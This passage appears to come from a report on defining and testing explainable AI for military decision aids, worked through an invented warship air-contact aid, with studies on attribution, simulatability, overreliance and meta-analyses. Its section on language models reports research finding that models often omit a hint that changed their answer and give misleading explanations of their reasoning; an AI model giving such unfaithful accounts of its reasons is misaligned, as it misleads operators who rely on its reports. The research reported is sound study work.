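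| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The shares add up to 0.70, as they should, but they don't show that part of the score depends on speed and altitude together. Speed alone adds 0.3 and altitude alone adds 0.1, so the final score would be 0.6 if the inputs worked independently, but it is 0.9. The other 0.3 appears only when the aircraft is both fast and low, and the method splits it equally between the two inputs.

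Suppose another aid has the same scores as before for no inputs and for both, but scores 0.65 with speed alone and 0.45 with altitude alone. Its shares are also 0.45 and 0.25, although its inputs do not interact. An operator looking at the attribution could not tell the two aids apart.

The difference matters if the operator doubts the speed reading. An operator who subtracts speed's share from 0.9 would expect a score of 0.45 without it. That is right for the second aid, but the first aid's score would fall to 0.3. If the threshold for "hostile" were 0.4, only the first aid would change its label.

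This attribution would also fail a single-deletion test, even though the arithmetic is correct. Removing speed lowers the first aid's score by 0.6, and removing altitude lowers it by 0.4. These drops are not proportional to the shares, and they add up to 1.0 because each includes the whole interaction. Two reasonable measures of faithfulness can therefore give conflicting results for the same explanation.

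With two inputs, an explanation can solve this by listing the interaction separately, for example 0.3 for speed, 0.1 for altitude and 0.3 for both together. But ten inputs have 45 pairs and 1,023 possible combinations of all sizes. In a blog post about a talk by Ulrike Luxburg, Jessica Hullman describes a method that adds such terms step by step, and a proof that it recovers the model's function once it includes interactions between as many inputs as the model's largest interaction. By then the explanation of a complex model may be unreadable. The standard version stays short by averaging over the interactions, so a designer has to give up some detail or some readability.

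### Predicting what the aid will do

To find out whether people understand an aid, testers can ask them to predict its output. Researchers call this simulatability, but they use the word more loosely than Lipton does, because people don't have to work through the calculation. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new case. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered version. For example, an operator might see contact 41 labelled "hostile", with an explanation, and have to predict the label if the contact were flying at 2,000 metres.

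Such tests are easy to get wrong. If people see an explanation of the same case they are tested on, it may give away the answer. LIME's display, for example, includes the predicted output. If the model is usually right, people can also score well by ignoring the model and giving the answer they think is true. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided both problems by testing people on separate cases, balanced between those the model got right and those it got wrong.

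The participants were 32 students with some training in computing or statistics. They studied a model's outputs for film reviews or income records and predicted its outputs on test cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made their predictions again. Of five kinds of explanation, LIME raised the students' accuracy on the income records by about 11 percentage points, and explanations based on a similar known case raised it by about 10 points in the counterfactual tests. The margins of error were nearly as large as these gains. These were the only clear improvements among 20 comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance. The experiment was too small to show that the other explanations do nothing.

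The students also rated how well the explanations revealed the model's reasons. These ratings did not appear to predict how much an explanation helped in the counterfactual tests. An explanation that combined several methods was among the best rated but brought no clear improvement. Ratings may indicate whether operators will read an explanation, but an operator can be satisfied with one that misleads them about what the aid will do next.

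People can predict many outputs without any explanation, so the result that matters is the gain. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide it by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, it removes 6 of every 20 errors, a normalised gain of 30 per cent.

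Researchers do not agree on what this kind of test measures. Hase and Bansal use it to measure interpretability, Mayne and colleagues faithfulness, and Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, usefulness. It most directly measures understanding, because an unfaithful rule can predict outputs well and an operator who predicts them perfectly may still make bad decisions. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) notes that few studies had examined whether explanations help people predict the true answer rather than the model's. A tester needs to ask both what the aid will call contact 41 and what contact 41 is.

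### What an explanation adds to a decision

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) argues that researchers should judge an explanation by how much it could improve a particular decision. The tester first specifies the possible actions, the facts that are uncertain when the person chooses, and a score for each combination of action and fact. The scores can penalize shooting down an airliner far more than making a needless radio call.

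They then consider an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each situation occurs and always makes the best choice given the information available. This person gains nothing from an ordinary explanation, because the method computes it from inputs and an output that the person already has and can use perfectly. Explanations can help real operators only because people overlook information or don't fully use it.

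The ideal decision-maker is still useful as a benchmark. Suppose 20 of every 100 contacts are hostile and each correct decision scores one point. Always answering "not hostile" would be right 80 times. Let R(x) be the share of correct decisions an ideal decision-maker would make with information x.

| Quantity | Formula | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value: the most that information about individual contacts could add | R(all inputs) − R(no information) | 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 |
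| Human-complementary value: what operators' decisions leave unused | R(all inputs) − R(operators' decisions without explanation) | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
| Behavioural value: what the explanation changes in a trial | operators' accuracy with explanation − accuracy without | 0.93 − 0.90 = 0.03 |

The three-point improvement is larger than it looks, because operators could have gained only five. If they had had almost no room to improve, the tester could have predicted a disappointing trial before running it.

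Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words LIME identified as important raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting words at random raised it by 7, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 10. The random highlighting carried no information about the model's reasons, so it was an unfaithful explanation that still helped. It may have made people read more carefully or follow the model more often, but we can't tell which from the figures.

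In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. They added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already captured, so a better layout would probably not have helped.

Valuing decisions in this way also changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose an operator knows that the aid labels about 90 per cent of such contacts correctly, while they get about 70 per cent right on their own. The operator accepts the aid's label, which this time is wrong. Under the usual definition, this counts as overreliance. Hullman objects that the choice was sensible given what the operator knew, and that the definition confuses misjudging the aid's reliability with choosing badly. A tester can separate the two by asking operators, before they decide, how likely the aid is to be right.

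### Accountability and learning

Explanations may be useful for reasons other than improving decisions. A reader commenting on Hullman's post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* describes a radiologist who is responsible for a diagnosis. The radiologist may reasonably refuse to follow a black box, even one more accurate than most experts, because "the machine said yes" is a poor defence when something goes wrong. An explanation that lets them review the advice could make them willing to use the tool, even if it made their decisions slightly worse.

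Another reader describes an AI counsellor that advises a student against studying physics because women who do so tend to regret it. If the counsellor explains that the department mistreats women, the student may enrol out of principle. Measured only by regret, the explanation made the decision worse, but the student would surely want to know about the mistreatment. Hullman accepts that a fuller theory should account for explanations when the stated decision problem may be the wrong one.

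Learning causes a similar difficulty. An explanation might not help with contact 41 but could teach the operator, over several months, that the aid handles slow aircraft badly. A one-afternoon trial would miss this. The decision framework can cover some of these cases if testers score later decisions, or if they treat an engineer's choice of what to repair as the decision. The framework deals less easily with a person's claim to be told why an official acted against them, because that claim does not depend on what they do with the answer.

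Accountability is another reason for explanations to be faithful. Random highlighting might be acceptable if only accuracy on hotel reviews mattered, but it would be worthless to an inquiry into the loss of an airliner.

### Whether language models give their real reasons

Language models can give reasons for their answers, either in reasoning text they generate before answering or in an explanation afterwards. To test whether these reasons are faithful, researchers can ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours answer C. If the model switches to C, a faithful account should mention the hint.

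*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 models with publicly available parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint in 40 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87 per cent of the reasoning texts but only about 29 per cent of the final answers. An operator who sees only the final answer could therefore miss a reason that appears in the reasoning text. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

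Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests become less informative as models improve and stop following the hints. They tested whether explanations help predict a model's answers to similar questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease when one or two details change. Across 18 models, the normalised gain from the explanations was between 11 and 37 per cent. However, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictor models got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, a model's explanation was that it would not take active measures, but it took them when the experimenters swapped the sexes of the people involved.

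These gains are only partly evidence that models' explanations reflect their own reasons. When the explanation came from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain was just 2 to 4 percentage points smaller, so most of the benefit did not depend on a model explaining itself. That is mildly encouraging for using a separate language model to explain the radar classifier, but such a model has no information about the classifier beyond what developers give it.

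The predictors in that study were also language models. Hong and Roth included people, who predicted a model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions more accurately after reading its explanation. How much an explanation helped depended on how the researchers altered the question, so a tester could make the explanation look better or worse by choosing different test cases.

People do much worse when they try to identify which steps in a reasoning text influence later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted sentences from models' solutions to simple arithmetic problems and recorded which deletions changed a later sentence. They then asked 80 graduates to pick the influential sentence from four. The graduates were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This shows that a text can read like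 an orderly argument even when its sentences do not depend on each other in the way they appear to. The test concerned the next steps in the text, not the final answer, so it does not show that readers misunderstand why a model reached its conclusion.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit these explanations, partly because a model can give different answers and reasons for the same input. A tester should therefore run each case several times. If a rationale names a specific cause, the tester can also change that input and rerun the aid. For example, if the rationale for contact 41 cites low altitude but the label stays "hostile" at every altitude, altitude alone did not determine the label.

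## How testers can choose and state a definition

Testers have to decide what "explainable" will mean in their test before they can pick a method. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) recommends defining the term first in its 2024 guidance on human-systems integration, which concerns whether people can use a system effectively and safely in their jobs.

### What the Pentagon recommends

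The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives government test teams a summary of the CDAO's guidance. The department accepts that XAI has many definitions and reports that the CDAO defines it as how a system provides the "why", meaning the causal reasons for its internal logic and output, in a way that human operators can understand. Testers should identify which definition they have adopted, then measure how the system's explanations affect mission performance and operators' decisions.

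XAI is one of 13 concepts in the guidance, and several of the others overlap with it.

| Concept | What testers should do |
|---|---|
| Mental models | Find out how operators think the system works and how well this lets them predict its behaviour. |
| Interpretability of information | In operational tests, measure whether operators can understand the information during realistic spikes in workload. |
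| Explainable AI | Identify the definition, then measure the effect of explanations on mission performance and decisions. |
| Trust and reliance | Measure operators' trust in different conditions and compare it with the system's performance. |
| Workload | Measure workload in normal conditions and, within safety limits, in abnormal ones. |
| Training quality | Assess training with representative operators, not with engineers, contractors or hand-picked crews. |

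The recommended action for XAI does not mention workload. A tester who followed only that action could measure how explanations affect an operator who has nothing else to do, so it makes sense to combine it with the actions for interpretability and workload. "Interpretability" has yet another meaning here, as a quality of the information on the screen.

The CDAO's definition requires explanations to give true causes that the operator can understand, but the measurement the CDAO recommends covers only what happens to decisions. Testers who adopt the definition therefore need to take that measurement and also check whether explanations are faithful and whether operators understand them.

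Testers will have to build much of the test themselves. The guidance lists existing behavioural tests, surveys and interview methods for most of its concepts, but the CDAO notes that no off-the-shelf measurements exist for XAI. Deletion tests and prediction tests are a start, though someone still has to choose the cases and decide what score is good enough.

The guidebook contains two other uses of "XAI". One is in a section on visibility, which means access to information about how a model reaches its outputs. Those who need this access include developers and testers, who want evidence that a model is right for good reasons and not just by chance on a few test cases. The department lists four diagnostic approaches to XAI: finding the most influential inputs, LIME, adapted software tests, and monitoring the model while it runs.

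One of the adapted tests changes an input in a way that should have a known effect. For instance, changing contact 41's track number should not change its label. Monitoring can store a model's inputs and outputs for investigators, much as a flight recorder does. Testing and monitoring are both valuable, but neither requires showing the operator anything.

The glossary gives a third definition, in which XAI is a blanket term for methods "intended to improve user and stakeholder understanding" of the reasons behind a model's outputs. Under this definition, a method qualifies if its developer meant it to improve understanding, even if it doesn't.

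*Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) is the guidebook's first edition. Jordan and Sparrow invited readers to help with a second, but in April 2026 the *Developmental Test and Evaluation* web page of the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering listed no new updates. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is a separate work on a related subject.

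Programmes may still face requirements that do not define "interpretable" or "explainable". *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) includes a checklist item on whether a military AI system's requirements "prioritize the development of interpretable and explainable AI models".

### How researchers support their claims

Published research gives testers little help in choosing a definition. *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, reviewed studies of recommendation systems, which suggest things such as films or products, often with explanations. It relied on published studies because developers do not always release data on their own evaluations. The review examined how researchers described explainability and interpretability, and how they tested their claims. The descriptions varied from paper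 to paper, and researchers did not clearly distinguish the two terms.

The reviewers identified five ways of evaluating a system. Testers of the warship's aid might work through contact 41 (a case study), compare two explanation methods (a comparative evaluation), adjust a setting that controls the explanation's length (parameter tuning), ask operators for their opinions (a survey), and observe operators using the aid at sea (an operational evaluation).

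CSET distinguishes between correctness (whether researchers built a system to their own specification) and effectiveness (whether it works as intended in the real world). In the research it reviewed, researchers tested correctness far more often, but CSET cautions that other areas of AI research may not show the same pattern.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, counted how often researchers test explanations with people. With a librarian's help, they searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of research papers, for "XAI" and phrases such as "interpretable machine learning". After excluding reviews and papers not in English, they had 18,254 papers. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation", "human feedback" or "end-user interview". Three people scored each of the 253. The team set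 aside 16 as off topic and found that in 128 of the other 237, researchers had tested their method with people.

The headline figure of 0.7 per cent is those 128 papers divided by all 18,254. It is probably too low. The second search would miss an abstract that described only a "user study" or mentioned "participants", and the team did not read the roughly 18,000 papers that the search left out. The total of 18,254 may also include papers that are not really about XAI. CSET's *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* similarly warns that some papers use a keyword for trustworthy AI without discussing the subject.

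Nauta and colleagues classified papers individually and found that one in five reported testing explanations on people. Suh and colleagues found only 0.7 per cent in a broader set of papers, and they point out that even a tenfold error would raise that figure only to 7 per cent. The true share is uncertain, but both reviews suggest that most researchers who propose an explanation method do not try it on people.

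The tests that did involve people were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Many researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared its explanations with obviously worse ones, such as explanations with grammatical errors. Some papers without a human test claimed that their method was explainable by design and so did not need one. A navy that asks a supplier for "evidence of explainability" could receive a weak test of this kind, or no human test at all.

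### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels, according to who takes part and how closely the task resembles the real one.

Application-grounded evaluation uses the real task and the people who do it. For example, trained operators might judge contacts in a realistic simulator with and without explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the benefit of the system's explanations with that of explanations written by people, which gives testers an idea of how much help is possible.

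Human-grounded evaluation also involves people but simplifies the task, so testers can often recruit members of the public and run larger experiments for less money. Participants might pick the better of two explanations or predict the model's output.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no human subjects. Testers use a formal measure, such as the number of rules in a model, as a proxy for explanation quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this works best when earlier experiments have shown that people can understand that kind of model. It can also suit methods that are too immature for human tests, or cases where such tests would be unethical.

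Each family of definitions calls for different evidence.

| What the definition claims | Evidence that would support it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| People can follow the model (Lipton, Rudin) | Operators work out the aid's label for new contacts by hand in the time available. | Human-grounded, or functionally grounded if testers only count inputs or rules |
| The system gives accurate information about its output (National Academies' stricter definition, in part) | Testers alter the inputs, rerun the aid and find that the explanation was right. | Functionally grounded |
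| The intended person understands the system (Miller, DARPA) | Operators predict the aid's labels for altered contacts better after using the explanations. | Human-grounded |
| Explanations improve decisions (the CDAO's recommended measurement) | Operators accept fewer wrong labels without rejecting many more right ones. | Application-grounded |

Many definitions require testers to collect more than one kind of evidence. For example, NIST (2021) calls for explanations that are both accurate and understandable to their recipients, so a tester would need to rerun the aid on altered inputs to check accuracy and test people to check understanding.

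Application-grounded evaluation is the most realistic of the three, but it cannot replace the others. Random highlighting improved people's judgements of hotel reviews, so a good result in the simulator would not prove that an explanation was faithful. A perfect score on altered inputs, however, would not show whether operators had time to read the explanation.

### Working from the job to a definition

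Testers can choose among these claims by starting with the person who needs the explanation, in this case a qualified operator on watch. An engineer repairing the model or someone investigating an accident would need a separate definition.

Test participants should match the users named in the definition. Suh and colleagues question results from college students when the intended users are pilots or doctors. They also cite evidence that experts can greatly overestimate how well they understand explanation methods they helped design, so the aid's designers would be poor participants.

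The operator decides whether to accept the label "hostile" for an air contact. Whether to fire is a separate decision that depends on much information the aid does not process. If testers described the decision as broadly as "air defence", they might credit the explanation with results that came from the radar or the crew.

Testers then need to specify the workload: how many contacts the operator is following, how often radio messages arrive, and how long the operator has to decide. Operators may not read an explanation on a busy watch, even if it helps them on a quiet one. The CDAO advises measuring workload in normal and abnormal conditions, which is a good reason to specify at least two levels.

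The definition should also specify what information the aid must give. "Reasons for the label" is too broad, since a persuasive but false rationale could satisfy it. "A change in altitude that would reverse the label" is better because a tester can make the change and rerun the aid.

Such a check requires access to the aid, which the navy has to arrange in the contract. The Department of Defense warns that traditional data rights may not give the government key information about a machine-learning component. Testers cannot check faithfulness directly if the supplier will not let them run the aid on altered contacts, so it helps to choose the definition before the navy signs the contract.

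The definition also needs to state whether the explanation appears with the label, when the operator asks for it, or after the watch has ended. If it requires only that the explanation be "available to the operator", the supplier could put it three menus down, where a busy operator wouldn't look.

Finally, before seeing any results, testers should decide what would count as failure. Suppose operators judge 1,000 contacts that the aid has labelled "hostile", of which 900 are hostile and 100 are not.

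| | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Label and explanation | 30 | 90 | 120 |

If the definition mentioned only overreliance, the explanation would pass, because operators accepted ten fewer wrong labels. If it counted all mistakes equally, the explanation would fail. A fairer comparison gives accepting a wrong label a weight of w and rejecting a right one a weight of 1. The explanation is then worthwhile if

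10 × w > 45, so w > 4.5

In other words, treating an airliner as hostile would have to be more than 4.5 times as bad as dismissing an attacker. The testers have no special authority to decide that, so the navy has to set the weight. It may want different weights in peacetime and in war.

### A full statement for the warship's aid

With those choices made, the testers could write the following statement. The numbers are invented.

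> In this test, version 3 of the contact aid is explainable if its explanations help a qualified operator on watch decide whether to accept the label "hostile" for an air contact. They must help both on a quiet watch, with five contacts and few radio messages, and on a busy one, with fifteen contacts and a radio message every 20 seconds. The operator has 15 seconds for each decision. The explanation appears with the label on the main display. It names one input and the smallest change to it that would reverse the label, or states that no change to a single input would do so. The aid fails if more than 5 per cent of the explanations prove false when testers alter the inputs and rerun the aid, or if the explanations give operators a normalised gain of less than 20 per cent in predicting the aid's labels for altered contacts. It also fails if, on either watch, adding the explanation to the label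 does not lower the share of wrong "hostile" labels that operators accept by at least 10 percentage points, or raises the share of right "hostile" labels that they reject by more than 2 percentage points. Finally, it fails if, on either watch, operators miss the time limit in more than 5 per cent of decisions, or answer at least 5 per cent fewer radio messages than with the label alone.

The statement names a version because a pass for version 3, for example, would not carry over to version 4. The Department of Defense notes that retraining a model changes its performance, generally by an unpredictable amount.

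The test compares operators who see the explanation with operators who see only the label, because the claim is about the explanation. A very accurate aid might lead to good decisions without any explanation.

The limits on accepting and rejecting labels also imply a judgement about how harmful each error is. With 900 right labels and 100 wrong ones, people using an aid that only just passed would accept 10 fewer wrong labels but reject 18 more right ones. The navy should agree to these limits only if it considers accepting a wrong label at least 1.8 times as bad as rejecting a right one. If half the 1,000 labels were wrong, the same percentages would mean 50 fewer wrong labels accepted and 10 more right ones rejected, and the minimum ratio would fall to 0.2. The navy therefore needs to estimate how often the aid will be wrong at sea before it can judge whether the limits are sensible.

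### The same aid under several definitions

Suppose the aid is a neural network, and 970 of its explanations prove true when testers rerun it on 1,000 altered contacts. Operators predict 70 per cent of its labels correctly without explanations and 79 per cent with them, a normalised gain of 30 per cent. With explanations, the share of wrong "hostile" labels they accept falls from 40 to 26 per cent on the quiet watch, but only from 48 to 45 per cent on the busy watch. The aid stays within all the other limits.

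| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton's simulatability | Fails | No operator could work through the network's calculations. |
| The guidebook's glossary | Passes | The developer intended the display to improve understanding, which was true before the test began. |
| The CDAO's definition | Arguably passes | The explanations are nearly always true, and operators can use them to predict the aid. |
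| The model statement | Fails | On the busy watch, the explanations reduce acceptance of wrong labels by 3 percentage points instead of 10. |

The supplier could truthfully advertise the aid as explainable under the CDAO's definition, although on a busy watch it gives little of the benefit the navy wanted. The separate results also show that the explanations are accurate and that operators understand them, so a new explanation method would probably not help much. The developer should first find out whether busy operators are reading the explanations.

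### Building to the test

A supplier that knows the limits has a reason to design for them. It might put a red border around every "hostile" label, so that operators become suspicious of all such labels and accept fewer wrong ones. It might also adjust the explanations until they work well on contacts like those in the test. Simple stand-in measures are especially easy to exploit. For example, if the definition allows only five rules, the supplier can write five very complicated ones.

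Testers can publish the definition and still keep the test contacts secret. The Department of Defense recommends independent test data that developers have not used to train the model, and the same precaution makes sense for testing explanations. The red border might lead operators to accept fewer wrong labels, but it would probably also lead them to reject more correct ones, which would break another limit. If a supplier's system stayed within every limit when real operators used it on unfamiliar contacts under a realistic workload, it would be close to what the navy needs.

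These precautions will not stop all gaming. After several rounds, a supplier may learn what sort of contacts the testers tend to use, and the testers will have to write new ones. But a vague definition is easier to exploit, because the supplier can wait for the results and then choose the meaning that makes them look best. With the invented results, it could report that 97 per cent of explanations were true and omit the busy watch.

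### Comparing systems

Definitions written for particular jobs make it harder to compare systems. If every programme writes its own definition, a defence ministry cannot easily rank twenty aids, and researchers cannot combine the results. Each test team also has to design its own measurements, which takes time and makes mistakes more likely.

Some loss of comparability is unavoidable. According to Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, an explanation that meets the goals of one field will often not meet those of another. A common score for a warship's aid and a medical one would therefore mean little. Testers can use the same definition for two aids that do the same job. For programmes with different jobs, they can at least use the same method to count how often users accept wrong labels and reject right ones. CSET recommends that policymakers invest in standards for AI safety evaluations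 and in people who can judge whether an evaluation works in a given context.

Testers should publish the underlying counts as well as the verdicts. Suppose explanations reduce the share of wrong labels that operators accept from 40 to 30 per cent for aid A, and from 20 to 12 per cent for aid B. Under a rule that requires a fall of 10 percentage points, A passes and B fails. A navy that looked only at the verdicts would therefore buy A, even though, if the operators and contacts were comparable, operators accept A's wrong labels two and a half times as often as B's.

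## How explanations change whether people accept advice

Testers can count the wrong labels that operators accept and the right ones they reject to see whether an explanation changed decisions, but they can't tell from these counts how it did so. The explanation may have helped operators check the advice, or it may have made both right and wrong advice more convincing. The difference is easiest to study without a deadline, because people can then choose how long to spend checking.

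### Two routes from explanation to decision

Suppose the aid labels contact 41 "hostile" and gives the missing transponder reply as its main reason. The operator checks the ship's receiver and finds it has been faulty since the start of the watch. The missing reply is therefore not evidence that the contact is hostile, so the operator reviews the other evidence and rejects the label. If the receiver had been working, the operator would have had better reason to accept the label than before the check. When explanations lead operators to check the aid's reasons in this way, they accept fewer wrong labels without rejecting many more right ones.

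Another operator reads the same explanation, finds it sensible and accepts the label without checking anything else. Giving reasons makes an aid seem competent, but it is easy to find a plausible reason even for a wrong label. Explanations that work by persuasion therefore lead operators to accept more labels, both right and wrong.

An operator may check labels carefully at the start of a watch and stop after twenty have turned out to be right, so the wording of an explanation does not determine whether the operator checks carefully.

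### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide strategically whether to engage with an explanation, weighing the effort and benefits of doing the task themselves against those of relying on the AI. On this view, overreliance is avoidable, and an explanation reduces it if it makes checking the AI's answer easy enough to be worth the effort.

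In a simplified version of this account, the operator checks a label when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the operator's estimate of the chance that the label is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, L is the harm avoided by catching it, and c is the time and effort the check takes. Suppose the operator thinks that one label in ten is wrong, a check would reveal 60 per cent of mistakes, and catching a mistake avoids 100 points of harm. A check is then worth 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 6 points. If searching through all the sensor data takes 8 points of time and effort, the operator accepts the label unchecked. An explanation that points to a single reading might reduce this to 3 points, which would make checking worthwhile.

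The same formula applies to persuasion. If a fluent explanation convinces the operator that only one label in fifty is wrong, a check seems worth just 1.2 points. The operator then skips it when checking means losing 3 points, even though its real value is still 6.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 participants, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people accepted wrong answers. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard, perhaps because following a marked route takes much less effort than finding one.

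One objection to this account is that people rarely know the numbers it assumes they weigh. An operator who never learns which labels were wrong has to guess p, and an explanation can distort the guess. The account can also fit almost any result after the fact, since a researcher can always say that people who did not check must have found checking too much effort. The maze experiments partly answer this second objection because they deliberately varied the effort and benefits involved and then observed what people did.

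### Whether people can verify the advice

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful for a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify that the AI's answer is correct, so describing the AI's reasoning is not enough. They also think that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation, which would account for many disappointing experiments.

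For example, the operator can confirm that contact 41 is low, closing and silent and still not know whether it is an attacker or an airliner. A flight plan that matched the aircraft's position would do much more to show which it is, but a feature attribution doesn't include one.

The claim seems too strong if verification means proof. Suppose 10 of every 100 labels are wrong, and the explanation contains a visible error, such as the wrong altitude, for 6 of those 10 and for 5 of the 90 right ones. An operator who spots such an error cannot be sure that the label is wrong, but the chance that it is has risen from 10 per cent to about 55 per cent (6 in 11), which is a good reason to look further.

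Fok and Weld could reply that this is a weaker form of verification. But if any helpful evidence counts as verification, the claim becomes true almost by definition. Testers can avoid the argument by measuring whether operators get better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

### One hundred contacts

In this invented example, the aid labels 100 contacts and gets 90 right. The same operator judges comparable sets of contacts with the label alone, with a persuasive explanation added, and with an explanation that helps the operator check the label.

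| | Label only | Persuasive explanation | Checkable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted, out of 90 | 86 | 89 | 86 |
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 10 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Hit rate | 95.6% | 98.9% | 95.6% |
| Correct rejection rate | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Overreliance rate | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1.95 |

People decide correctly when they accept a right label or reject a wrong one. With the label only, they make 86 + 3 = 89 correct decisions. Both explanations raise this total, so a tester who reported only accuracy would call both a success, even though the persuasive one raises overreliance from 70 to 90 per cent.

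The operator with the persuasive explanation makes 90 correct decisions, but so would someone who accepted every label without looking. The operator and the aid together do better than the aid alone only with the checkable explanation.

The rates in the table come from these formulas:

hit rate = right labels accepted ÷ all right labels

correct rejection rate = wrong labels rejected ÷ all wrong labels

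overreliance rate = wrong labels accepted ÷ all wrong labels

The overreliance rate is 100 per cent minus the correct rejection rate, and the underreliance rate is 100 per cent minus the hit rate. Hits and correct rejections here describe how the operator treats the advice. In other research, a hit may mean that the operator detected a hostile aircraft.

Sensitivity is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, separate from a general willingness to accept it. A common measure comes from signal detection theory:

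d′ = z(hit rate) − z(overreliance rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. An operator who accepts right and wrong labels equally often has a d′ of zero, whether they accept nearly all or hardly any. In medicine, "sensitivity" means the share of ill people whom a test identifies, not d′.

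The persuasive explanation makes the operator more willing to accept labels and slightly worse at telling right labels from wrong ones. The operator accepts three more right labels and two more wrong ones, so the explanation does more harm than good if accepting a wrong label is more than 1.5 times as bad as rejecting a right one. The checkable explanation makes the operator much better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

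With only ten wrong labels, changing two decisions moves the overreliance rate by 20 percentage points. A real trial would need many more cases where the aid is wrong.

### The average effect on accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, people chose from a fixed set of answers, and the researchers knew which was correct. Haag compared explained AI advice with no advice in one analysis and with unexplained AI advice in another.

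| | Explained advice against no advice | Explained advice against advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4,589 | 7,706 |
| Standardised difference in accuracy | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 0.28 to 0.76 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

A standardised difference is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If people's accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points around the average, a standardised difference of 0.52 would mean a gain of about 5 points, and 0.09 would mean a gain of about 1.

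The larger figure includes the benefit of the AI's answers. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, which is a small gain. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, which Haag cites, also found a small benefit from adding explanations to AI advice, but it was not statistically significant.

The small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that its design, conduct or reporting had distorted the result. Common concerns were unclear random assignment and excluding participants after the experiment began. Compared with AI advice alone, adding explanations had an effect of 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

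Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk, so the exact size of this pattern is uncertain. It did not appear in the comparison with no advice, where the low-risk studies found the larger effect. Still, the best-conducted studies give little reason to expect explanations to raise accuracy much.

When explanations were compared with AI advice alone, five unusual results out of 68 accounted for most of the variation between settings that Haag emphasises. Without those five, the estimate was 0.10, and the remaining results varied only slightly more than they would by chance. Removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more consistent, but this still suggests that explanations usually bring a small benefit and that large gains or losses are exceptions.

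The kind of explanation made no clear difference. The estimates were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, with wide and overlapping margins of error.

Researchers cannot tell from these averages whether explanations helped people check the advice or persuaded them to accept it. Haag measured the share of correct decisions, and both kinds of explanation raised that share in the example of 100 contacts. To distinguish the two effects, researchers have to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

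### Persuasive rationales from language models

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, looked at right and wrong advice separately. They recruited 320 people online to predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Each participant saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, a language model. All but one group also received a written rationale, which the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

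After six practice cases, participants made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right. The rationale appeared word by word, partly to discourage skipping, and participants could answer only once it was complete.

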